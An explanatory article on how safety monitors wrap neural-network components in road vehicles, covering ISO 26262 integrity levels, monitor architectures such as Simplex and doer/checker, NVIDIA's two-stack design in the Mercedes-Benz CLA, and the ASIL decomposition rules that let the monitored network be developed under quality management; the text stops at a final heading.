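# Safety monitors for learned components in vehicles, and the case for developing the monitored component under quality management

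## Learned components, integrity levels and quality management

Some software in modern road vehicles learns its behaviour from data. A neural network can learn to find pedestrians from labelled camera images, or to steer from recorded drives. Such learned components handle tasks that hand-written code cannot, but manufacturers have trouble developing them to the standards that the industry applies to brakes, steering and airbags. A common solution is to add a safety monitor, a separate function that checks the learned component or the vehicle's behaviour and triggers a fallback action, such as braking, when either crosses a limit. The monitor then carries the strict safety requirements, and the manufacturer develops the learned component under quality management (QM), the ordinary quality-controlled process for software without a safety rating. Whether the standards permit this division,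 and whether it makes the vehicle safe, depends on what a safety rating measures.

### How ISO 26262 rates a hazardous event

ISO 26262 is the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) functional safety standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. It defines functional safety narrowly, as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctions of these systems. Engineers who apply the standard begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. They list the ways a function could malfunction and combine each with driving situations to identify hazardous events, such as a car veering to one side at motorway speed.

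*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm (2026), sets out the three ratings that each event receives and the table that combines them. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light or moderate injuries) and S2 (severe injuries that the victim will probably survive) to S3 (life-threatening injuries with uncertain survival). Exposure is the probability that the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would do harm, from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). Controllability describes whether the driver or other people could still avert the harm, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). The outcome is either quality management (QM) or one of four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A (lowest) to D (highest). Events at S0 or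 C0 need no integrity level, so the table starts at S1, E1 and C1.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
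| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

In the table, the sum of the three class numbers determines the level. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Half of the 36 cells contain QM and only one contains D.

A fault that makes the steering pull hard to one side on a motorway would be rated ASIL D, because the crash may kill (S3), cars spend much of their time at such speeds (E4) and the driver has no time to counter the movement (C3). Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a milder case, in which a hands-off driving assistant switches itself on where it should not. The driver remains responsible for controlling the car. They rated the event S2 and C2 and arrived at QM. The table gives QM for these ratings if the exposure is E2, but ASIL A if it is E3.

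The engineers then write a safety goal for each event, such as "the steering must not move without a command". *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) explains that the ASIL passes from the event to the goal and on to every requirement derived from it. None of the three ratings depends on how often the component goes wrong. A network that errs daily receives the same ASIL as one that errs once in a decade if their errors would have the same effects.

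Automation raises the ratings, because a driver who has stopped watching the road can no longer control much. If nobody on board can intervene, only the C3 column applies, and just three of its twelve cells are rated QM, all for rare events that the victims would probably survive. A learned component that perceives or drives will therefore seldom be rated QM directly from the table. The usual route to QM is ASIL decomposition, which lets developers split one safety requirement over two sufficiently independent elements and lower the level of at least one.

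### Failure rates for hardware, rigour for software

ISO 26262 is the automotive adaptation of IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety-related electronics in chemical plants, machines, railways and elsewhere. IEC 61508 defines Safety Integrity Levels (SILs) from 1 to 4, with 4 the highest, and sets numerical failure limits for each. The table below lists these limits, from Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems*, with the corresponding risk reduction factors from the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024).

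| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure per demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 |

The hourly rates apply to functions that work continuously or must act more than once a year, which includes nearly everything that steers or brakes a vehicle. The two right-hand columns apply to functions that are needed only rarely, such as an emergency shutdown valve. At SIL 3, a continuously working function must have fewer than one dangerous failure per ten million hours (about 1,100 years) of uninterrupted operation.

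Engineers can calculate such figures for hardware. Memory chips and valves age and break under stress, and experience with many similar parts yields a failure rate. Rausand separates these random hardware failures from systematic failures, which follow deterministically from a cause such as a mistake in the specification or the program, and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or the way people operate the system. Software errors are systematic. They are in every copy from the day of release, and the same input in the same state produces the same wrong result each time. Engineers therefore can't calculate a software failure rate beforehand by adding up the rates of individual parts.

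For software, an ASIL therefore specifies how rigorous development must be and sets no failure probability. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, state the underlying principle that, with an adequate level of rigour, developers can reduce the residual risk from software failure to an acceptable level. Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, applies this principle through tables that grade how strongly it recommends each method at each ASIL. It recommends graceful degradation, in which a system gives up less important functions to preserve the vital ones, at ASIL A and B, and strongly recommends it at C and D. It makes no recommendation about independent parallel redundancy at A and B, recommends it at C and strongly recommends it at D. A developer who claims ASIL D for a program claims to have done the work the standard sets out for that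 level.

### QM, malfunctions and functional insufficiencies

QM is the classification below ASIL A. The company specifies, reviews and tests QM software as it would any other product, and ISO 26262 adds no safety requirements. Salay and colleagues write that a QM element "does not require safety management". The label indicates how much safety rigour a requirement needs, not the quality of the software, which can perform superbly or badly and still be labelled QM.

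The CCAM Taxonomy (*Malfunctioning behaviour*, 2025), a glossary from an EU project on automated driving, defines a malfunction as a failure or unintended behaviour of a component or system "with respect to its design intent". Suppose a single bit flips in memory and turns a measured distance of 8 metres into 72, so the car fails to brake for an obstacle that its sensors measured correctly. The hazard analysis in ISO 26262 is designed for events of this kind.

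A pedestrian detector can miss a person in a wheelchair beside a parked van because its training images contained few such scenes, even when the hardware is intact and the program runs exactly as its developers built it. The cause is a functional insufficiency, which ISO (2022) defines in a separate standard, ISO 21448, as an insufficiency of either specification or performance. The typical causes listed there include an inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, and ISO specifically names machine learning as a technology to which they apply. ISO acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers only deviations from it.

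The ASIL table rates the consequences of malfunctions, so neither a QM rating nor an ASIL D rating for the pedestrian detector indicates how often it will miss the wheelchair.

### Why a neural network fits these schemes badly

ISO 26262 assumes that developers can specify completely what a component must do, and then check each stage of the work against the one before. They cannot write a complete specification for perception. Salay and Czarnecki tried to define a pedestrian using partial rules. An object in a standing posture with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this rule misses a person in a wheelchair. An object at least 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall is almost certainly not a pedestrian, which rules out lampposts but not dustbins. Even these partial rules depend on concepts such as "leg" and "torso" that nobody can define exactly in terms of pixels.

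Training examples take the place of the missing specification. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls such a specification permanently incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every possible combination of inputs. Safety then depends on whether the network responds sensibly to inputs that fall between the examples. A training set may also under-represent dangerous cases because they tend to be rare.

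Reviewers also cannot check a trained network line by line, as they do conventional safety software, where they trace each requirement to the statements that fulfil it. A network consists of a huge number of numerical weights, and reviewers can learn almost nothing from reading them about how it recognises a child. Salay and colleagues point out that retraining on a slightly different training set, or even on the same one, can produce a network with a quite different internal structure, so developers cannot readily reuse earlier safety assessments.

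Finally, a trained network still makes errors after correct development. Programmers can in principle eliminate every error on inputs they already know about, so Part 6 treats each failed unit test as serious at every ASIL. Machine-learning engineers expect a trained network to get some of its test cases wrong. Hardware engineers also accept a small residual failure rate, but they do so because physical parts break at random, as Salay and Czarnecki note. A network's errors resemble programming errors in that the same image produces the same mistake every time, but some remain, as in hardware, because no known process removes them all.

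A detector that processes ten images a second and makes a serious error on one image in 10,000 produces 3.6 errors an hour, while even SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. This comparison is too harsh, because the next image usually corrects a single error and most errors endanger nobody. To close the gap, however, a developer has to show how many errors become dangerous, which a test score alone does not measure. The National Academies concluded in 2025 that today's learned components do not yet meet the standards for safety-critical use, because their statistical training gives little weight to rare events and nobody can guarantee that they will perform equally well in all the conditions they encounter.

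### Which software methods carry over

In 2017 Salay and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada examined how well the software techniques in Part 6 suit machine learning. They counted 75 techniques, of which 34 concern individual software units and the rest the architecture that connects them. They assumed that machine learning would appear only inside units and sorted the 34 into those that apply directly, those that need adapting and those that make no sense for a trained model. Fault injection applies directly, since testers can break links in a network or alter its weights at random. A walk-through needs adapting. The rule against using one variable name for several purposes makes no sense for a network, which has no variable names. About 40% of the unit techniques made no sense for a trained model, whether the researchers counted all of them or only the recommended ones.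 Many strongly recommended techniques did carry over, but mostly at the lower ASILs.

The 2018 assessment by Salay and Czarnecki covered every process requirement in Part 6 and listed 83 methods. (The difference of eight matches the number of coding guidelines on the longer list.) To find out how much damage each obstacle does, they calculated a score for each ASIL a:

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

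Here C(m) is 1 if method m still works under the obstacle and 0 otherwise, and R(m, a) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. The score is the weighted share of methods that still work. Averaged over the four ASILs, the score with only the specification missing was 0.50 for verification methods and 0.52 for testing methods. For a component that has a specification but that nobody can interpret, it was 0.26 for verification methods and 0.97 for testing methods.

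A perception network usually presents both obstacles at once, but the published scores do not cover that case. The combined share cannot exceed the lower of the two separate shares, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods can be used without adaptation. The weights come from the standard's own recommendations and do not reflect how many faults each method finds. The scores therefore measure how much of the standard applies to a network, rather than how much safety is lost.

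Most of the architectural mechanisms in Part 6 for detecting and handling errors, such as range checks and graceful degradation, work for a network much as they do for a program, but plausibility checks and external monitoring work only to the extent that developers can specify correct behaviour. Salay and Czarnecki proposed new requirements to fill the gaps in Part 6. One is a decision gate under which developers must program a function instead of using machine learning if they can specify its safety requirement completely. Another requires a written specification of the training and test data.

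These results apply to the first edition of Part 6, from 2011, and to machine learning as it stood in 2017 and 2018. ISO (2018) has since issued a second edition, which it reviewed and confirmed as current in 2024. Most of the new material on learning has appeared outside ISO 26262. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, explicitly including those of algorithms based on artificial intelligence (AI). ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO moved to publication in October 2024, provides a framework for AI in road vehicles, from safety requirements and data quality to the evidence for an assurance argument.

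ISO 26262 is under revision. UL Solutions' *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast that the third edition would tailor Part 6 to machine learning and not appear before 2027. On 14 October 2026 ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which deals with supporting processes. The draft's scope still includes malfunctioning behaviour and excludes nominal performance, so it would not cover a detector that works as built but misses a wheelchair.

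In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki offered an alternative for developers who cannot supply or afford the rigour that an ASIL requires. These developers could leave the network's error rate as it is and wrap the network in a fault-tolerant architecture that prevents its errors from causing vehicle failures.

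## How a safety monitor wraps a learned component

In the usual form of this architecture, the learned component outputs a proposed action, and a safety monitor controls whether that action reaches the actuators, the devices that steer, accelerate and brake. The monitor only has to detect a dangerous proposal in time and command a safer action. Developers can often specify a limit for this purpose, such as a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead, even though they cannot write a complete specification of good driving.

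A driverless car is travelling on a motorway, with nobody on board who can take over. Its learned controller, a neural network, takes in camera images and proposes an acceleration and a steering angle ten times a second. A separate monitor uses its own range sensor to measure the distance to whatever is ahead, and can apply the brakes.

### One monitoring cycle

Each cycle begins with sensing. The network receives an image, while the monitor receives a distance and the car's speed. The network then makes its proposal, for example to stay in the lane at a steady 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The monitor calculates whether the car could still stop after carrying out the proposal. For a speed v, a brake response time t of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration b of 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is

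d = v · t + v² / (2b) = 30 · 0.2 + 30² / (2 · 6) = 81 metres

Suppose a lorry has broken down in the lane. When it is 100 metres away, the monitor passes the proposal, because the car will be 97 metres away at the next check and can still stop. At 83 metres, the monitor must reject the same proposal. The car could still stop from there, but a tenth of a second later only 80 metres would remain, which is too short to stop in. A monitor therefore has to check the situation a proposal leads to, because checking only the current situation could make it react one cycle too late.

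When the monitor rejects the network's acceleration command, it carries out its fallback action, in this case braking. It also needs a rule for returning control. If it released the brakes as soon as the distance was sufficient, the network could accelerate again immediately, and the car would alternate between braking and accelerating. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it away. For example, the monitor might wait until the gap is 20 metres longer than necessary. In some designs it waits for a person to confirm that the vehicle can continue.

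The network may also fail to send a proposal in time, and the monitor has to treat this the same way as a rejected proposal. Many systems detect such failures with a heartbeat, a regular signal that a computer is running. A heartbeat is weak evidence that the driving software works, because a timer can keep sending it after most of that software has crashed or begun to compute nonsense.

### What monitors check and how they intervene

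Engineers have developed several forms of this pattern, which differ mainly in what the monitor checks and what happens after a rejection.

| Form | What the monitor checks | What happens on rejection |
|---|---|---|
| E-Gas | Whether the engine produces more torque than the pedal position permits | The system limits or cuts engine power |
| Simplex | Whether a simple backup controller could still recover from the current state | The backup controller takes over |
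| Doer/checker | Whether the doer's command keeps the vehicle within a safety envelope | The checker blocks the command and triggers a fallback action, often a stop |
| Safety cage | Whether the command lies within limits for the current driving situation | The cage reduces the command to the permitted range |
| Certified control | Whether evidence from the main controller supports the proposed action | The monitor blocks the action or substitutes a safer one |

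The E-Gas concept dates from when carmakers replaced the cable between accelerator pedal and engine with electronics. A working group of German manufacturers standardised it for petrol and diesel engines. Level 1 of the software controls the engine. Level 2 uses a simpler calculation to work out how much torque the pedal position permits, compares this with the torque the engine is producing, and reduces power if the torque is too high. Level 3 checks the computer. A separate chip sends test questions to the processor and shuts off the engine's power if the answers are wrong or late.

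Level 2 works because the pedal position largely determines the correct torque. No comparable signal determines where a driverless car should steer, so monitors for learned components usually check whether an action is dangerous, which is easier than checking whether it is correct.

Lui Sha and colleagues devised the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. A complex, high-performance controller normally runs the system while a simple, carefully verified one stands by. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) explains how designers choose when to switch. Designers define a safe region of states that are within the system's operating limits and free of outcomes such as collisions. Inside it is a smaller recovery region, from which the simple controller can always regain control without leaving the safe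 region. The system switches to the simple controller at the boundary of the recovery region.

If the motorway car is travelling at 30 metres per second and brakes are its only backup, that boundary is 81 metres from the lorry. At 60 metres the car has not yet hit the lorry, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

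Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner, who work on the safety of automated vehicles, describe a doer/checker pair. The doer drives, and the checker enforces a safety envelope, a boundary around the states that the designers permit. The checker may simply stop the vehicle, whereas a Simplex backup can often continue the journey. The designers place all the safety requirements on the checker. This is attractive when the doer is a neural network, but it works only if the doer cannot cause harm on its own. To test this, Koopman recommends imagining that the doer knows every detail of the design and is trying to cause an accident. If it could succeed, the doer is relevant to safety, and its developers must give it a sufficiently high integrity level.

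The motorway car fails this test because its network could steer into the central barrier at full speed, and a monitor that measures only the distance ahead and can only brake might not prevent the crash. The developers would have to extend the monitor so that it can check and override the steering, or develop the network's steering to the integrity level required for that hazard.

Designers can also weaken a sound checker by trying to make it less cautious. A simple checker might require such a wide margin around obstacles that it stops the vehicle from entering an alley wide enough to drive through. Some designers then let the doer override the checker whenever the doer rates a manoeuvre as safe, which means a faulty doer can override the checker when the manoeuvre is unsafe. A checker that better distinguished safe manoeuvres from unsafe ones would avoid this problem, but it would need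 more complex software, all of which the developers must build to a high integrity level.

The safety cage that Heckemann and colleagues proposed in 2011 intervenes more gently. It uses the vehicle's sensors to assess the situation and limits what a complex function may command. If the network commands an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared and the cage permits at most 1, the car accelerates at 1 and the network stays in control. This advantage disappears when only full braking can prevent a crash, because the permitted range then shrinks to a single value and the cage acts as an emergency brake.

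In all these forms, the monitor needs reliable information about the vehicle's surroundings. Jackson and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argue that getting this information is the main difficulty for driverless cars, because interpreting sensor data is more complicated and error-prone than controlling the car. A standard Simplex design has a backup controller, but both controllers depend on the same perception software, which usually includes large neural networks.

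They think giving the monitor its own simpler perception system does not solve the problem. They want a monitor to be verifiable (small enough for mathematical proof or exhaustive testing), tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it keeps the vehicle safe in a wide range of typical conditions). A monitor could be perfectly tolerant by never intervening, or perfectly sensitive by never letting the car move, but to be both it has to distinguish real obstacles from harmless ones, and the software that can do this is too complex to verify. Automatic emergency braking, for example, is useful but may brake too late to prevent a collision, so it is not sensitive enough to guarantee safety.

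Jackson and colleagues therefore proposed certified control, in which the main controller must submit a certificate with every action it proposes. The certificate contains the action, sensor readings that show it to be safe, and optionally an interpretation of them, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The readings could be lidar points (distances measured with laser pulses) that show a clear path ahead. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which ones to submit but cannot invent any. The monitor only checks whether the evidence meets fixed criteria, and blocks the action if the evidence falls short. Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one, as with a sudoku, so the monitor can be small enough to verify however complex the controller's algorithms are.

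This removes the perception and control software from the trusted base, the part of the system on which safety depends, although the sensors and actuators remain in it. It also creates a new kind of false alarm, because the monitor intervenes even on an empty road if a bug prevents the controller from assembling a valid certificate. Jackson and colleagues also assume that a logical argument can justify the controller's decisions. They contrast this with end-to-end learning, in which a single network connects the sensors to the actuators. The motorway car's network outputs only an acceleration and a steering angle, so its developers would need additional software to find the evidence for a certificate.

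### Tests of a Simplex monitor on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built two working systems on the assumption that neural networks are untrustworthy. Each system ran on a single chip, which a hypervisor (software that lets several operating systems share a computer) divided into two isolated parts. The network ran in one part. The monitor and the simple controller ran in the other, which had sole access to the motors and to the sensors the monitor relied on.

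The first system was an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motorised arm has to keep balanced upright. The monitor combined the angles and angular velocities of the rod and the arm into a vector x and calculated an instability index:

I = xᵀPx

The matrix P defines an ellipsoid around the balanced position. The researchers made the ellipsoid as large as they could while keeping it inside the region from which the simple controller can restore balance. The index is 0 at the balanced position and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid, where the monitor switched to the simple controller. The monitor returned control to the network only when the index had fallen below 0.1. In one test, the researchers pushed the pendulum and the network steered it towards instability. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which restored balance, and then returned control to the network.

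In theory the monitor should have predicted the state one step ahead, as the motorway car's monitor does at 83 metres, because a single bad command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery. The researchers left this out because their ellipsoid was a cautious estimate and computing time was short. The control task ran every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured round trips between the two parts of the chip, including the network's calculation, took 3.98 milliseconds. In their experiments, no command carried the pendulum beyond recovery.

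The second system, a small rover, is closer to the motorway car. Its network received three lidar distances (ahead and 45 degrees to either side) and proposed a speed and a rate of turn every tenth of a second. The monitor defined three zones by the distance to the nearest obstacle. It capped the rover's speed at 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone. In the inner zone, it stopped the rover and kept it stopped until a human operator acknowledged the stop. The design combines a safety cage in the outer and middle zones with a simple checker in the inner one.

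Nesti and colleagues tested the rover in the corridors of their laboratory. They sent it towards an obstacle at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second, and the zones stopped it in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated a cyberattack that doubled the network's commands. The monitor capped the speed where the rover came too close to the walls, and the rover completed the course. The researchers recorded no false alarms or missed obstacles.

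The researchers do not report how many runs they made, so the results give no failure rate. The network could not exceed 1 metre per second in normal operation, so the speed caps took effect only when the researchers raised its speed commands. They also kept the side zones small, because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor two metres wide. The monitor and the network used the same lidar, so a false reading could have caused errors in both. The motorway car avoids this weakness by using a separate range sensor. However, the car has far less room for error because, with equal deceleration, it needs a hundred times as much distance to brake from 30 metres per second as the rover needs from 3.

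### Second channels, voters, diagnostics and supervisors

A vehicle may also have a second full driving channel, a safeguard that is easy to confuse with a monitor. This channel has its own perception and planning, so it can continue the journey, or at least reach a safe stopping place, if the first channel fails. It does not by itself detect that the first channel is wrong, so the vehicle still needs a monitor or another way to decide when to switch.

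A voter compares the outputs of several channels, usually three, and selects the majority or the middle value. It needs no definition of a safe action. Voting works well for three sensors that measure the same temperature, but badly for driving decisions. One network may output a path to the left of an obstacle and another a path to the right, and a value in between would lead into the obstacle. Networks trained on similar data may also give the same wrong answer.

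Hardware diagnostics, such as Level 3 of E-Gas or error-correcting memory, check that the computer works properly. They can catch a flipped bit, but they won't catch the error when a network running on intact hardware fails to detect a person in a wheelchair.

A human supervisor can judge a much wider range of situations than any monitor, but reacts slowly and becomes less attentive during long uneventful periods. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues consider even a handover to the driver problematic. A supervising driver can still lower the required ASIL through the controllability rating, but this reduction does not apply to the motorway car's monitor.

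### NVIDIA's two stacks in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

The Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car, combines several of these safeguards. It runs DRIVE AV, driving software from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Ali Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes two parallel stacks, or chains of software. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end AI stack does the core driving, while a classical safety stack adds "safety guardrails" and redundancy in sensing, planning and execution.

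Ksenia Se, who rode in the car with Kani for the newsletter Turing Post, gives an example. The end-to-end model may detect a gap in traffic and propose a right turn at a red light where the rules forbid it, and the classical stack then blocks the turn. heise online's test-drive report, *On the road in the Mercedes CLA with Level 2++*, likewise says that the end-to-end model makes proposals and the classical stack checks them.

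NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a different trigger at the CES trade show in January 2026. According to TechInformed (2026), he said that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler stack when confidence is low. A diagram from NVIDIA (2025) includes both ideas. Its labels refer to safety guardrails, anomalies and uncertainty, and to a choice between a validated end-to-end plan and a fallback plan.

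The classical stack can therefore veto a plan, as a checker does, and apparently also supply its own, like a Simplex backup or a second driving channel. The evaluator that chooses between the plans is then critical to safety, because a sound fallback plan is useless if the evaluator wrongly accepts a dangerous one. In these descriptions NVIDIA does not explain how the evaluator measures confidence, whether it is itself a learned component, or what share of the end-to-end model's errors the classical stack catches. Kani points out that Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, named the CLA its best performer of 2025. That award reflects how the whole car performs, including how well it protects passengers in a crash, and does not measure how well one stack checks the other.

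NVIDIA states integrity levels for the layers underneath the two stacks. The testing company TÜV SÜD certified the operating system DriveOS 6.0 and NVIDIA's automotive development process to ASIL D. NVIDIA said in June 2026 that the next generation of the operating system, Halos Core, also complies with ASIL D. An NVIDIA product page describes the classical stack as "safety-certified" without naming an ASIL, and the June 2026 description of the rule-based guardrail functions gives no level either. None of these documents assigns an ASIL or QM to the end-to-end stack.

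An ASIL D operating system can prevent a fault in one program from corrupting another, but the programs that run on it do not inherit its rating. The CLA looks like a highly rated monitor around a network developed under quality management (QM), but NVIDIA has not publicly described it that way.

The CLA also has a human supervisor, the driver. Its system is Level 2 on the industry's scale of driving automation, which means the car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. La Rocco reported in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* (October 2026) that Mercedes had launched the system in China and North America and planned to offer it in Stuttgart and Munich from the end of the year.

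NVIDIA and Mercedes plan to use the same pairing in a future S-Class for robotaxi services. Soares, in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, describes end-to-end and classical stacks running in parallel. The car is designed for Level 4, where it must handle its own failures within defined conditions, without a human driver. Waymo's driverless taxis already operate at that level, and a validation layer checks their learned model's plans. Kani told Quartz that NVIDIA's system would need more computing power than the current car's single chip provides, as well as redundant sensors, including lidar. It would also have to catch the errors that a driver in the CLA can still correct.

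## From monitor to QM: the argument and the ASIL rules

In a car without a driver, the monitor is the last safeguard against the network's errors. The argument for developing the network under QM starts from this arrangement. If the monitor stops every dangerous proposal, a poor network can make the car slow or jerky but cannot make it unsafe, so its developers need no integrity level. This conclusion follows only if five premises hold:

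1. Engineers can write the hazard as a condition that a simple program can evaluate. In the motorway car, the condition is that the stopping distance exceeds the distance to the object ahead.
2. The monitor has trustworthy information with which to evaluate the condition. The range sensor has to report the broken-down lorry, and must not mistake a bridge for one.
3. A fallback action makes the vehicle safe in the time left. Braking from 30 metres per second takes about five seconds, and the car then stands in a motorway lane with traffic coming up behind it.
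4. The monitor and the learned component do not fail together, now or after retraining. Heavy spray could blind both the camera and the range sensor, and a larger retrained network could slow down a monitor that shares its chip.
5. No hazard remains that neither the monitor nor other safety work covers. A monitor that measures only the distance ahead does nothing when the network steers into the central barrier.

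Part 9 of ISO 26262 contains the rules for lowering an ASIL. They deal mostly with joint failures and cover the other premises much less. Neither the first edition of Part 9, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), nor the second covers nominal performance, so a developer could follow every rule on splitting requirements and still have a range sensor that misses some lorries.

### Three routes to the label

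Developers can arrive at QM in three ways, which need different evidence.

| Route | Label | What the developers must show | Where the rule stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard rating gives QM | QM | No hazardous event that the component can cause reaches ASIL A | Part 3, Clause 7 (2011) |
| The monitor takes the whole safety requirement | QM | The component cannot interfere with the monitor | Part 9, Clause 6 (2011 and 2018) |
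| Developers decompose an ASIL D requirement | QM(D) | Monitor and component each meet the requirement, and they are sufficiently independent | Part 9, Clause 5 (2011 and 2018) |

Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, expects the safety goals of driverless cars to have generally high ASILs, because there may be nobody on board who can take over. The motorway car's collision with a lorry is rated ASIL D, because slow or stationary traffic ahead is common enough for exposure class E4.

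The monitor does not improve this rating if it belongs to the item, the standard's word for the function under analysis, because engineers rate an item without counting its own safety mechanisms. *Decomposition Scheme in Automotive Hazard Analysis* points out that they can count risk reduction by facilities outside the system, so the rating depends on where they draw the boundary. A manufacturer could draw it around the network alone and treat the monitor as an outside facility. The network's rating would fall, but the vehicle would depend on the monitor as much as before, and somebody would still have to develop the monitor to the network's original level.

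The second option is to give the safety requirement to the monitor alone. The developers write the safety concept so that the monitor meets the requirement whatever the network proposes. The network then has no safety requirement of its own, and its label is plain QM, with no letter in brackets. The developers must still show freedom from interference, meaning that no failure in the network can spread to the monitor and disable it.

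Without that evidence, the software on a shared computer is only as trustworthy as its least rigorously developed element, according to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electronics industry association. Schildbach writes that everything on the computer has to meet the highest ASIL present unless the developers separate the programs. A memory protection unit stops the network's program from overwriting the monitor's data. A watchdog preserves the order and running time of each task, so that a slow network cannot use up the monitor's processing time. End-to-end protection lets the receiver of a message detect whether software along the way has corrupted it. Schildbach expects this separation to be difficult in automated vehicles because they concentrate so many functions on a few central computers.

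Freedom from interference is a weaker requirement than independence, which also rules out common-cause failures. The weaker requirement is defensible here because the safety case assumes that the network may be wrong at any moment. A voltage dip that disrupts both computers is then dangerous only because it disrupts the monitor, and the monitor's developers have to deal with that at ASIL D anyway. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, also let a monitored network count as non-safety-related, but only after an analysis of common-cause as well as cascading failures.

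### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

ASIL decomposition counts the network toward meeting the safety requirement, at least formally. The two resulting requirements must be redundant (clause 5.4.3; clause numbers here and below refer to the 2011 edition unless another year is given), which means that each must meet the initial requirement by itself (5.4.4). If the elements are not independent enough, both keep the original ASIL (5.2). Two copies of the same software are generally not independent enough, so adding a second copy of the network would not lower the network's ASIL.

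Clause 5.4.10 lists the permitted splits. The table's entries for ASIL B and A come from the documentation of No Magic, a modelling-software company.

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets records the level of the safety goal and stays the same however often developers split the requirement (5.4.9). An ASIL D requirement can be split into C(D) and A(D), and the C(D) part can be split again into B(D) and A(D), leaving three elements at B, A and A. Engineers remember the permitted splits by counting QM as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, since every permitted split preserves the total. This arithmetic is not based on a theory of failure probabilities. *Decomposition Scheme in Automotive Hazard Analysis* objected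 that standards had presented such concepts "without any justification".

A network that cannot meet any ASIL can use only the last split in each row, so the monitor has to keep the full original level. An equal split of ASIL D, with B(D) for each element, would still require developing the network to ASIL B. QM adds zero in the arithmetic, which in engineering terms means that nobody has produced safety evidence about the QM element, so all the confidence that an ASIL D requirement calls for has to come from the monitor. Clause 5.4.7 recommends giving the safety mechanism the highest level in any such split, on the grounds that safety mechanisms are generally smaller and less complex than the functions they protect.

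Several duties stay at the original level whichever split the developers choose:

- The hardware targets do not change (5.4.5 in both editions). Schildbach gives the ASIL D target as 10 FIT, or ten random failures in a billion hours, and the computer that runs the network still counts towards it.
- Decomposition does not in general apply to the part that selects or switches between channels (5.2). In a design like the Mercedes-Benz CLA's, the evaluator that chooses between the two stacks' plans could not take a lower level merely because there are two stacks.
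- If switching an element off does not prevent the violation, the developers have to show that the remaining elements will be available when needed (5.4.8).

The second and current edition of Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) keeps decomposition in Clause 5 and coexistence in Clause 6, and adds an annex of example architectures for both. Its list of main changes to the whole series includes more guidance on dependent failures but no new rule for splitting an ASIL.

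### A motor controller

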